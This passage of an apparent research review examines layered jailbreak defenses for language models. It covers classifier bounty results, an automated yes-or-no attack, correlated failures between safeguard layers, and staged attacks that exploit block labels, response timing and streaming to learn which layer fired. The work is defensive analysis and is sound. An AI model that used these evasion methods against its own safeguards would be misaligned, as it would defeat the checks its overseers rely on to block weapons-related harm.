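Anthropic's results look far better. Its Constitutional Classifiers are separate models trained on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype with an input classifier and an output classifier. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part, trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

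By the team's estimate, participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to jailbreak the prototype. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it wasn't usable as a product. The team reported only automated tests on prepared prompts for a more practical version. That version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds its training hadn't covered, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers.

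People later found ways past the two-classifier design, including the code words and scattered questions that led Anthropic to develop its exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues then compared four systems, again by paying people to break them. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The last column below gives the 95% interval for each rate, assuming discoveries come at random and at a steady pace.

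| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The rates fall steadily down the table, but the evidence for the last drop is weak. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the oldest system's rate. If the final system had been no better than the oldest, testers would have expected to find between three and four vulnerabilities, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time.

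The case for improvement is stronger if we pool the three newer systems, which had 8 discoveries in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. If the true rate hadn't changed, a gap this large in the newer systems' favor would appear by chance a little over 4% of the time. The comparison is still imperfect because the systems guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000 and replaced four of the eight questions before the last two rounds. Higher rewards should have made the newer systems look worse, so they don't explain the improvement, but the new questions could have been easier or harder to answer.

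Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no attack got all eight questions answered in the required detail. Four attacks on the oldest system got all eight answered, after an average of 27 hours of work.

Who does the testing seems to matter as much as how long they spend. Nobody in the paid program found an attack that got answers to all eight questions from the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, although they needed automated tools and substantial effort.

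In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported the first fully automated attack to beat Anthropic's classifiers. Until then, over 3,700 hours of human attacks had produced one complete success. The attacking program's only feedback was whether the classifier had blocked each query. The attack needed about 660,000 queries, which cost roughly $330. On harmful biology questions that the program hadn't practiced on, it raised the answers' score for technical detail from 0% to an average of 25.5%, and to 68% with some additional prompting. The same method beat OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 with about 800,000 queries and $210.

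These costs exclude the months the institute spent developing the attack and the several weeks a researcher at a leading AI company needed to reproduce it with the institute's help. The institute also ran the attack on accounts that the developers had exempted from bans. An ordinary account would probably lose access long before its 660,000th query, so the result is much stronger evidence against the classifiers than against the whole system around them.

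The attack doesn't appear to make the model much less useful, either. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) applied it to 25 harmful biology questions on each of three protected Claude models. Between 92% and 100% of the queries got past the classifier Anthropic was then using, and the models lost less than 5% of their capability. The two earlier attacks that Cunningham and colleagues measured had cut Claude Opus 4's science score by a third or more. A jailbreak that weakens the model so little resembles the isoniazid-resistance mutations that slow the tuberculosis bacillus little or not at all. Anthropic and OpenAI added countermeasures after the institute warned them, but this later result suggests that those countermeasures may lie mostly outside the classifier.

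### Why the results differ

Three studies measured very different things. In one, attackers beat most of the defenses over 90% of the time. In another, they beat a layered defense on 12% to 45% of requests. In the third, they made one serious discovery in 198,000 queries.

| | Nasr and colleagues | Bayoumi and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues, final system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker had to beat | Usually one published defense | Added instructions and a self-check on a small model | A probe and a trained classifier around Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
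| What the attacker could see | In the filter tests, the detector's confidence score | The reply and the judge's verdict | What an ordinary user of the model sees |
| Budget | Up to 800 queries per scenario in the search attack | Ten tries per request | 198,000 queries across all testers |
| What counted as success | One completed attack | One harmful answer | One strategy that answers at least six of eight questions in detail |

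The definition of success alone can account for a large gap between reported success rates. Suppose an attack has a 45% chance of working on any given question, independently of the others. A researcher who counts harmful answers will report 45%, while one who requires the attack to work on at least six of eight questions will report about 9%. Requiring all eight would lower the rate to about 0.2%. The actual gap would be smaller, because a strategy that works on one question tends to work on others. The stricter definition is reasonable for weapons, where a novice would need correct answers to a long series of questions, but less suitable for harms that take only one answer.

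The rates also look small because they are calculated over all queries, and most queries in a bounty program are drafts and experiments. At the final system's measured rate of 0.0051 per thousand queries, human testers would find about three high-risk vulnerabilities in the 660,000 queries that the AI Security Institute's program used. Whether that rate is low enough depends on how many queries an attacker can send before someone intervenes.

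What attackers can see of a filter's output also matters, although it seems to affect how much effort an attack takes more than whether the attack is possible. Nasr and colleagues gave their search program each filter's confidence score, which shows whether a small change has helped. A deployed classifier normally reveals much less. The institute's program succeeded with only a yes or no, but it needed hundreds of thousands of queries instead of hundreds. The systems were different, so this comparison only roughly indicates how many more queries an attack needs when the score is hidden.

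Researchers have to hold the attack constant to see how much depends on the quality of the defense. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI report. In June and July 2026, they tested the leading companies' models with jailbreaks assembled from 67 known techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subject areas.

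| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

All four models faced the same pool of attacks and the same definition of success, so most of the difference must come from the defenses. The size of that difference helps explain why results from small open models and academic filters don't carry over to the best-protected systems. More capable models aren't automatically well protected, either. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), head of the AI Security Institute's red team, reported only a weak correlation between models' capability test scores and their resistance to jailbreaks ($R^2 = 0.097$). He credited the gains in resistance to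 engineering effort.

The zeros come from a static test, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge. They left out attacks that are revised against a live target, which work best against the strongest defenses. Even for the techniques they used, finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations is consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. There are more than 100 million possible combinations, so as many as 300,000 could be universal jailbreaks.

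Expert attackers still manage to jailbreak models, but they now need longer. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours. The institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that the same team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest version of ChatGPT. Six or seven hours is a serious obstacle for a casual user, but less of one if somebody publishes the jailbreak.

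Developers have begun to combine both kinds of test. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that old weaknesses hadn't returned, and also ran new automated attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 59% seems inconsistent with Sol's clean record on the FAR.AI leaderboard. OpenAI's set may be harder, since a company has good reason to keep the attacks that worked. But OpenAI presents the figure as a measure of the model's own refusals, while the FAR.AI team attacked Sol with its classifiers running, so the classifiers may have stopped many requests that the model would have answered.

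## Do the model's refusals and the classifiers around it fail on the same attacks?

Classifiers can make up for weak refusal training only if they catch the attacks that the model fails to refuse. A developer can judge the risk of cross-resistance by looking for what two layers have in common, then measuring how often they fail on the same attacks.

### What two layers can share

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists ways AI systems that write, defend and test software can come to make the same mistakes. For example, they may share training data, a base model or a training procedure. Buying the systems from different companies removes only some of this overlap, because companies tend to train on the same public data. Much of this also applies to AI safeguards, where four kinds of overlap seem most likely to cause cross-resistance.

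| What the layers share | How one change in the prompt could beat both | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (the network before safety training) | A wording that confuses the network confuses everything built from it | A model that checks its own answers |
| Training data | Neither layer has met attacks of that kind | Two classifiers trained on the same conversations |
| Definition of harm | Both layers treat a dangerous subject as permitted | Classifiers trained from one set of written rules |
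| The text they read | A disguise that works on one reader works on the other | An input classifier and a model that read the same prompt |

Anthropic's safeguards have at least two of these overlaps. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe and external classifiers on the same synthetic conversations, and took the probe's training labels from another classifier. If that classifier labels a dangerous answer harmless, the probe learns the same mistake.

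In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much a shared base model matters compared with shared data. They started with 75 small base models of 1 billion parameters each. Other researchers had trained three of these on each of 25 collections of text. Chang, Kuo and colleagues put each base model through the same safety training in two separate runs, producing 150 models, and sent each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts to every model 20 times. They then compared every pair of models by how often each prompt worked.

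| What the two models share | Correlation between the prompts' success rates |
|---|---|
| Base model and data | 0.984 |
| Data only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Most of the drop comes from training a new base model, even on the same data. Changing the data as well makes little further difference. McKenzie and colleagues recommend that developers build classifiers that differ from any public model an attacker could practise on, either by using private training data or by starting from an unpublished base model. Using an unpublished base model probably does more, if the result for small models holds for large ones.

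But 0.78 is still a high correlation. Suppose (with invented numbers) that two models each give in to a jailbreak prompt 30% of the time on average, and that the rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, the chance that both give in to the same prompt is

$$P = 0.3^2 + r \times 0.3^2$$

where $r$ is the correlation. That comes to 17.9% if they share a base model, 16.3% if they share only data, and 16.0% if they share neither. Independent models would both give in only 9% of the time. All the models had the same design and safety training, which may be why so much of the overlap remained.

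The most effective prompts also transfer well between models. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts that worked most often on one model and found that they worked only about 7% less often on a model from another training run on the same data. The study covers only refusals by small models, so it doesn't show how a model's refusals overlap with a classifier's decisions. It does suggest that using a different base model diversifies a defense less than adding a drug with a different target diversifies a treatment.

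A shared training method could also make the refusals and the classifiers fail on the same attacks. Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making a model behave safely, and asked which of seven circumstances would make each one fail. Three of the methods are cheap enough for wide use today. In one, people rate the model's answers; in another, an AI system rates them; and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three can fail in the same five circumstances, for instance if the model pretends to have safe goals during training. Debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal signals directly, are a more promising pair, because Dung and Mai judged that only one of the seven circumstances would defeat both. The comparison rests on argument, not experiments. It also concerns alignment, the attempt to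 make the model itself safe, so it applies at most to refusal training and not to the classifiers.

### Two instructions in the prompt and one check on the answer

The two defenses that add instructions to the prompt are the safety reminder and the markers that set off the user's message as data. The static tests by Bayoumi and colleagues allow a simple check of whether these defenses fail independently.

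Only 34.0% of the attacks on Qwen succeeded without a defense, so Bliss independence should apply only to those. The reminder, with a success rate of 23.3%, lets through 69% of them, and the markers, at 20.3%, let through 60%. If the two defenses were independent, the attack success rate with both would be

$$34.0\% \times \frac{23.3}{34.0} \times \frac{20.3}{34.0} \approx 13.9\%$$

To measure the combined effect of the two instructions in its layered defense, the team kept the answers that the model's self-check had blocked and counted how many were harmful.

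| Defense | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| Reminder | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Markers | 20.3% | 7.0% |
| Both, if independent | 13.9% | 2.6% |
| Both, observed | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Both, plus the check on the answer | 9.7% | 4.0% |

On Qwen, adding the reminder to the markers lowered the attack success rate by only 2 points, when it would have fallen by more than 6 if the two defenses failed independently. The gap is about 13 of the 300 requests, which could be chance. But the gap on Llama is in the same direction and proportionally larger, with 18 successful attacks when about 8 would be expected under independence. A likely reason is that both defenses work only if the model follows an added instruction, and a prompt that gets it to ignore one will often get it to ignore the other.

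The check on the answer stopped 26 of the 55 attacks that got past both instructions on Qwen, and 6 of 18 on Llama. The checker is the guarded model itself, but it reads only the finished answer, without the attacker's arguments. Two layers can therefore share a base model and still be useful together, although the smaller gain on Llama shows that this kind of checker is limited by the model's own judgment. The check also caused fewer false refusals than the added instructions. It accounted for 16 of the 49 harmless prompts that the layered defense refused on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama, and the instructions accounted for the rest.

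### A shared flaw, or just easier requests?

When Bayoumi and colleagues gave the attacker ten tries per request on Qwen, the two input defenses showed only limited cross-resistance, with a correlation of about 0.3 between their failures. The attacker beat the reminder on 73% of the requests where it also beat the markers, compared with 60.3% of all requests. If the defenses failed independently, the two percentages would be the same.

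Even this correlation needn't come from a shared flaw. Suppose half of the requests are easy for the attacker, who gets past each defense on 85% of them, and half are hard, with a success rate of 31%. If the defenses fail independently within each group, each fails on 58% of requests overall. But a request that gets past the first defense is more likely to be an easy one, so the second defense fails on 71% of those requests. The correlation is 0.3, close to what the team observed, although the defenses in this example have no common weakness beyond the difficulty of the requests.

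When the team repeated its attack, a quarter of the outcomes changed. If that rate is typical of both the undefended model and the layered defense, the two runs correlated at only about 0.4 to 0.5. In that case, the two input defenses overlapped less than two runs of the same attack on the same target did.

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old open model with weak refusal training, and ran a separate automated attack against each one. For comparison, they also attacked the model three times with no safeguard, and the results of those runs correlated at 0.62 on average. One of the seven safeguards was a separate classifier that reads both prompts and answers. The failures of the other six correlated at between 0.49 and 0.65, so no pair's failures were clearly more correlated than the results of repeated attacks on the bare model.

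The average correlation among those six fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171, after the researchers adjusted for how easily each request had succeeded against the bare model. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the same adjustment lowered the correlation by only 34%. That figure is less certain because the attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests.

The reason two layers fail together matters to the developer because the remedies differ. If the layers share a flaw, replacing one of them with a different kind of layer should help. If requests on some subjects are simply harder to block, a new layer may have trouble with them too, and the developer may do better to train every layer more on those subjects.

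A high correlation can also mean that the layers are doing nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 800 finished attack prompts through every safeguard. Two of the safeguards blocked none of them, so their failures had a correlation of 1, just as two drugs at useless doses would fail on the same bacteria. The researchers therefore recommend running every such test on the undefended model too, to show which layers have no effect.

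### When the classifier catches what the model misses

The most direct evidence comes from the same 800 prompts. Without any safeguard, the model gave harmful answers to about 74% of them. The separate classifier blocked 786 of the 800, so prompts that got past the model's refusals rarely got past the classifier, even though 100 of the 800 came from a search that targeted the classifier. This agrees with SecureBio's test of an early GPT-6.2 Astra, in which the classifiers apparently blocked requests that the model no longer refused.

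The attack may have made this easy for the classifier, because it put fluent sentences in front of each harmful request but left the request unchanged. A classifier could ignore the added sentences and still find the request. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second attack, in which another language model rewrote the whole prompt. It used about a thirtieth of the search budget and succeeded against the classifier on 19% of requests, compared with 3% for the first attack. The overlap between two layers therefore depends partly on the attack.

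Adding the other six layers to the classifier lowered the attack success rate from 3% to 2%, which is not a statistically significant difference. It also raised the refusal rate on a set of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones from 26% to 83%. This is like adding drugs to a combination therapy that cause side effects and bring hardly any benefit.

Without the classifier, the six remaining layers let through 57% of attacks. That is better than the strongest of them alone, at 65%, but worse than the 47% predicted by counting the requests that every layer failed to stop in separate attacks. Chance could explain much of the gap. Two layers that do nothing would each let through 74% of attacks, but because results vary from run to run (with a correlation of 0.62), separate attacks on the two layers would both succeed on only about 67% of requests. The pair would then appear to stop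 7% of attacks. The results for the two probes in the stack fit this pattern. The prediction from separate attacks was that 67% would get past both, but a direct attack on the pair succeeded 75% of the time.

### The case against stacking detectors

Nasr and colleagues doubt that adding more filters helps much. They write that stacking detectors "does not resolve the underlying robustness problem" and report that their attacks still got through when they combined several guardrails. They accept that detectors can stop unsophisticated attackers.

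However, their detailed results come mostly from attacking filters one at a time, and the filters are similar. Three of the four are small classifiers based on the language model BERT, trained on mixtures of harmless prompts and known attacks, with only slight differences in data and size. They are like drugs from the same family, so it would be surprising if combining them worked well. The results are a good reason not to add a second filter of the same kind, but they are weaker evidence against combining layers that work differently.

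The team also observed that many of the successful attacks didn't look harmful, so a filter couldn't have blocked them without also blocking many harmless texts. Adding more independent filters wouldn't solve this problem if they all read the same text. Most of these attacks were prompt injections, though, where a hidden instruction to delete a file can pass for an ordinary office note. A jailbreak aimed at weapons information has to produce that information in the answer, where a later check can find it unless the attacker disguises it.

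Research on image recognition offers some precedent for the pessimistic view. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found that an attacker could fool an image classifier and the detector guarding it at the same time. Nasr and colleagues see the same pattern in language models. Also in 2017, a team led by Warren He studied three defenses that each combined several weaker ones, and an attacker who adapted to them beat all three. Those attackers knew more about how the defenses worked than an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot does, so the results show what a well-informed attacker can do more than what is likely to happen.

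Layers that work in very different ways can fail almost independently, at least when attackers aren't adapting to them. In Yang's tests on the actions of AI agents, fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% of dangerous actions and an AI judge missed 10.5%, but both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. Combining judges from different companies helped much less.

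### Reading the model's signals as well as its words

An activation probe is a more practical way to add a different kind of layer. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two external classifiers, using about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work was not used to train the classifiers. They measured how similarly each pair ranked the exchanges by how suspicious they were. The probe and the larger classifier agreed less than the two classifiers did with each other.

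The team also combined classifiers in pairs by averaging their scores. Pairing the probe with the larger external classifier gave the lowest attack success rate, well below that of either alone, while pairing the two external classifiers brought only a modest gain. The probe and the external classifiers were trained on the same conversations, so the benefit probably comes from the probe using the model's activations rather than the text. One possible explanation is that a model has to work out what a coded request means before answering, so its activations may reveal a meaning that isn't apparent in the text.

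The comparison used a fixed set of past attacks, none of them designed to beat the combination. It also measured agreement over all the scores, which isn't quite the same as how often both layers miss an attack. Averaging differs from ordinary stacking, too. In Anthropic's final system, the score for an exchange that reaches the second stage is

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

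where a higher $z$ means more suspicion. Suppose the system blocks anything above zero, the classifier gives a score of 2 and the probe gives −3. The average is −0.75, so the answer goes out even though the classifier alone would have blocked it. Two drugs in a patient don't normally cancel each other in this way. In return, averaging can catch an exchange that both layers find slightly suspicious, and it lets the developer keep false refusals low.

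The probe may work well alongside an external classifier but poorly alongside the model's own refusals. The probe and the refusals both depend on the guarded model's internal signals, so an attack that changes those signals could beat both. Alotaibi and Ahmed saw something like this on Vicuna, where their better probe blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests but none of 100 fluent attack prompts, because the attack had pushed the probe's scores into the range of harmless prompts. On Llama-2, a similar probe blocked 49% of such prompts. These probes were simpler than Anthropic's, which reads every layer of the network, so Anthropic's may hold up better. Cunningham and colleagues didn't report how often their probe and the model's refusals fail on the same attack.

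### Should the last check see the question?

Separate checks on the prompt and the answer can both fail even when each accurately judges the text it reads. Anthropic's checks failed this way against scattered questions and code words. A patient who uses two pharmacists runs a similar risk, because neither sees all the prescriptions and can notice that the drugs interact badly.

Training the output classifier better can't fully solve this. An answer about food flavorings may be the same text whether the user is asking about cooking or using the flavorings' names as code for something dangerous. A classifier that reads only the answer has to give both the same score, so it can't block the dangerous one without also blocking the harmless one.

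An exchange classifier can tell them apart because it also reads the prompt. It also helps against scattered questions, because the model often has to reassemble the fragments in its answer, and the result tends to resemble the ciphers that the classifier has learned to block. Cunningham and colleagues got these benefits without special training by letting their existing input classifier read the answer as well. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got all eight target questions answered, and its inventor needed 100 hours to find it. The change made the safeguards about 50% more expensive to run than the older pair of classifiers, though the team later found ways to cut the cost.

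McKenzie and colleagues showed the output classifier only the model's response, so that a prompt that fools the input classifier can't fool the output classifier too. If an output classifier expected both the request and the response, they left the request blank. The self-check in Bayoumi and colleagues' defense follows the same reasoning.

Hiding the prompt from the last check removes one route to cross-resistance, because the attacker can't address that check directly, but it also removes the context needed to recognize some disguises. Which effect matters more depends on the attacks, and the two teams considered different ones. McKenzie and colleagues tested requests whose answers would be plainly harmful by themselves, and they expect real systems to include some classifier that reads both the prompt and the answer in ambiguous cases.

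A developer could also use both kinds of check. An attacker would then need an answer that looks harmless by itself and a prompt that doesn't reveal the disguise. Cunningham and colleagues mention this option but chose the simpler design, and McKenzie and colleagues didn't use exchange classifiers. Neither study therefore shows how much using both checks would improve protection or how many more false refusals it would cause.

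Even if an output classifier never reads the prompt, an attacker can still control part of what it reads by asking the model to repeat a particular string in its answer.

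## Must an attacker beat every layer at the same time?

A harmful request has to pass every safeguard before the user gets an answer, but an attacker can work out how to beat them one at a time if each response shows which layer blocked the request. A microbe that resists only one drug in a combination usually dies out, whereas an attacker can save a prompt that beats only one layer. The layers may then work more like single drugs given one after another.

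### An attack built one layer at a time

In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues at FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute tested this on a defense they built. One classifier checked the inputs to Qwen3-14B, an open model, and another checked its outputs. The best classifier they found was Gemma 2, a general-purpose Google model, prompted with a few examples. It outperformed ShieldGemma, which Google had trained from the same base model specifically to detect harmful text.

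The team set the thresholds so that the pipeline refused 15% of a set of harmless requests, a rate they call impractically high for most products. Some of those requests came from a collection that models often refuse by mistake, so the rate in ordinary use would probably be lower, but the thresholds still favored the defense.

The most dangerous requests came from ClearHarm, a set of questions about weapons with no innocent use. An answer counted as harmful only if an AI judge gave it the top score for both detail and credibility. The strongest ordinary attack, which rewords each request up to 40 times to make it more persuasive, never succeeded. In the staged attack, the researchers looked for something that beat one layer, kept it, and then looked for something that beat the next.

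| Attack | What the attacker could learn | Success on ClearHarm | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewording | Nothing about the layers | 0% | Not comparable |
| Staged | Which layer blocked each attempt | 71% | 507 GPU-hours, about $1,000 |
| Staged, prepared on a stand-in | Everything about the stand-in | 33% | 15 GPU-hours, about $30 |

The costs exclude the considerable computing time the team spent finding good settings. The 71% figure comes from the best of four finished versions of the attack.

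The rewording attack ignored the classifiers, while the staged attack adapted to the defense one layer at a time. The jump from 0% to 71% therefore combines the effect of adapting with the effect of working in stages, and the study can't separate them. A fairer comparison would give the same budget to an attack that adapts to the whole pipeline at once. Simple search arithmetic suggests that such an attack would need far more tries, but the study didn't include one.

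The stand-in used for the 33% result had classifiers built on a different public model with much simpler instructions, so the attacker didn't need a close copy of the target. But to save time, the researchers chose the most promising candidates by trying them on the target's individual classifiers, which a real attacker in this position couldn't do. They argue that the attacker could try combinations on the complete pipeline instead, but that would take more queries, and part of this attack's appeal is that it otherwise needs only about 40 per request on the real system.

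The stand-in attack also worked only if the output classifier read the whole answer at once. The team couldn't get a version to work against classifiers that check the answer as it is generated, as Anthropic's do. Commercial classifiers are probably also larger and better trained. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* reports that its tests covered only weapons topics in English.

The general approach carries over to commercial systems to some extent. McKenzie and colleagues found vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking the components separately. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, a FAR.AI post, reports that the group's work on GPT-5 led OpenAI to make fixes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that no universal jailbreak was found for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. But that was a static test, so it doesn't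 show what a staged attack on those models would cost.

### What a blocked request reveals

When McKenzie and colleagues wrote their paper, the developer interface for Claude Opus 4 showed which component had blocked a request. GPT-5's didn't, but an attacker could work it out over several queries from indirect signs such as response time. A pipeline that stops at the first layer usually responds sooner than one that stops at the last.

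The companies' current developer documentation describes similar signals. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three forms of refusal. A classifier's block has its own label and names the policy area, such as cybersecurity. A request that fails the input checks returns an error code, and the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text. Google's *Safety settings* lists Gemini error messages that begin with "Input blocked" for problems such as a suspected jailbreak. Google's general safety code is less revealing because it covers both blocked requests and blocked answers.

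OpenAI's signals depend on the customer and the subject. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, customers whose data the company doesn't retain may receive a special error code for a single suspicious request, sometimes after the answer has started. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says an extra check can make a response take longer. A long wait followed by an answer could therefore suggest to an attacker that the request looked suspicious but passed.

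These signals are deliberate. A company that builds a product on Claude needs to know why a request failed. Anthropic recommends sending blocked requests to another Claude model, and software can do this automatically only if it recognizes the block. A biologist whose harmless question gets no answer has to decide whether to reword it, apply for special access or report a mistake. Making every refusal look the same would deprive these users, as well as attackers, of useful information.

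Even without labels, streaming, which shows the answer while the model is still writing it, can reveal which layers a request has passed. If an answer starts and then stops, the user knows the request passed the input check and the model was willing to answer. A developer can prevent this by holding the text back until every check has finished, but then every user has to wait longer. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a compromise in which the company delays the answer only for users who may be breaking its rules, and shows them no text if the check fails.

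### Would hiding the source of a block help?

McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike, for instance by having the guarded model write the refusal even when a classifier made the decision. They also recommend running the remaining stages after an early one flags a request, so that the response time doesn't reveal which layer flagged it.

Neither measure would stop an attack prepared on a stand-in model, so the researchers want safeguard models to be private and unlike public ones. They also warn against offering the same classifier, or a close relative, as a separate moderation service. An attacker could then practice on that one layer directly, which would make the defense more like monotherapy.

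Running every stage takes fairly little extra compute when the pipeline would otherwise stop at the first block, because only blocked requests need the extra work. It is much less attractive for a cascade like Anthropic's. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, the probe sent only about 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier. Sending all traffic there would give that classifier about 18 times as much work and undo much of the compute saving that made the design practical.

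The same system averages the probe's score with the external classifier's, which should help here because the attacker can't easily tell which of them caused a block. Its designers chose averaging for other reasons. The combined decision is closer to two drugs acting at once than separate blocks from each classifier would be. The attacker can still tell a block from the model's own refusal, because they take different forms.

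Making every layer's refusal look the same also helps less as an attacker makes progress. For example, once they can reliably get past the model's refusal training, almost any further block must come from a classifier, whatever the message looks like. The AI Security Institute dealt with the two layers separately when it attacked Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. It used a basic human-written jailbreak to get past the models' own refusals, which it describes as much easier to beat, and aimed its automated yes-or-no search at the classifiers.

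### Ten tries or hundreds of thousands

One experiment seems to suggest that hiding information from attackers barely helps. The attacker used by Bayoumi and colleagues did almost as well against the layered defense when it couldn't read Qwen's replies (41 successes in 100, compared with 48 when it could). With no defense, the figures were 70 and 72. The researchers conclude that making refusals less informative is unlikely to help much.

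But the experiment didn't test whether it helps to hide which layer blocked a request. When the self-check blocked an answer, the attacker received only a refusal, with no label showing whether it came from the check or the model. Hiding the replies therefore removed the refusals' wording but little clear information about the layers.

The attacker had only ten tries per request, too. Suppose a system has two independent layers and 1 prompt in 100 beats each of them. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded has a 1 in 10,000 chance on every try. An attacker who knows which layer blocked the attempt, and can keep what worked, needs just two separate finds. The chance of making both within $N$ tries is

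$$1 - 0.99^N - N \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{N-1}$$

| Tries | Attacker learns only success or failure | Attacker knows which layer blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |

Hiding which layer blocked a prompt makes an enormous difference over a thousand tries but little over ten, because both attackers nearly always fail within ten. If an attacker does succeed that quickly, the most likely reason is that ordinary prompts beat the whole defense fairly often. Most of the 41 successes without replies were probably of this kind, and hiding the layer would not have prevented them.

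The staged attack used far more queries. McKenzie and colleagues' published settings imply about 260,000 queries for a single run against the input classifier, and they made 20 such runs. The institute's attacks also took hundreds of thousands of queries each. The number of queries probably explains a good part of why feedback mattered so much in one study and so little in the other, but probably not all of it, because the studies also used different models, defenses and attackers.

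If this is right, hiding which layer blocked a request could help a lot against an attacker prepared to make thousands of attempts, but does little against one who gives up after ten. The persistent attacker could still find a jailbreak, but the search would take longer, giving the developer more time to notice it. According to OpenAI, a customer whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning, and loses access to the model if they continue, usually after seven days.

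### What beating several layers costs the attacker

A jailbreak that gets past every layer may still produce a poor answer. When the researchers removed the classifiers, the staged attack's prompts succeeded less often against the model than the persuasive rewording did by itself. The researchers had developed each part of the attack largely without regard for the others, and the parts interfered, making some answers less helpful or off topic. A more carefully designed version might lose less of its effectiveness.

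If every layer takes a separate trick to beat, and each trick lowers the quality of the answer, the losses could accumulate, as fitness losses can in a microbe with several resistance mutations. Three tricks that each lower quality by 20% would leave about half of the original quality ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). Layers would then make a jailbreak harder to find and also make its answers worse.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, proposed a way to measure the loss:

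$$\text{loss} = \frac{A_0 - A_J}{A_0}$$

Here $A_0$ is the model's normal accuracy and $A_J$ is its accuracy on the questions it answers under the jailbreak. By a similar calculation, the two attacks that reduced Claude Opus 4's science score from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49% removed about 56% and 34% of its accuracy.

Only an expert can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, so Nikolić and colleagues used questions with known answers. They made models refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions, and then jailbroke them. In another test, they rewrote school arithmetic problems to be about bombs and other harmful things, which set off the model's real refusal training. They also wrote a version about unicorns and similar subjects, and kept only the problems the model could still solve in that form, to ensure that odd wording alone wasn't causing the errors.

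Of the eight kinds of attack tested, some reduced the model's accuracy by as much as 92%, while others barely reduced it, even when they got past refusals about equally often. Attacks that get an answer therefore often lower its quality, but not inevitably.

The loss has also been shrinking. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports tests of 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and other science questions. The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with the most time to think. Many of the jailbreaks put the question into a cipher, and the stronger models were better at decoding it.

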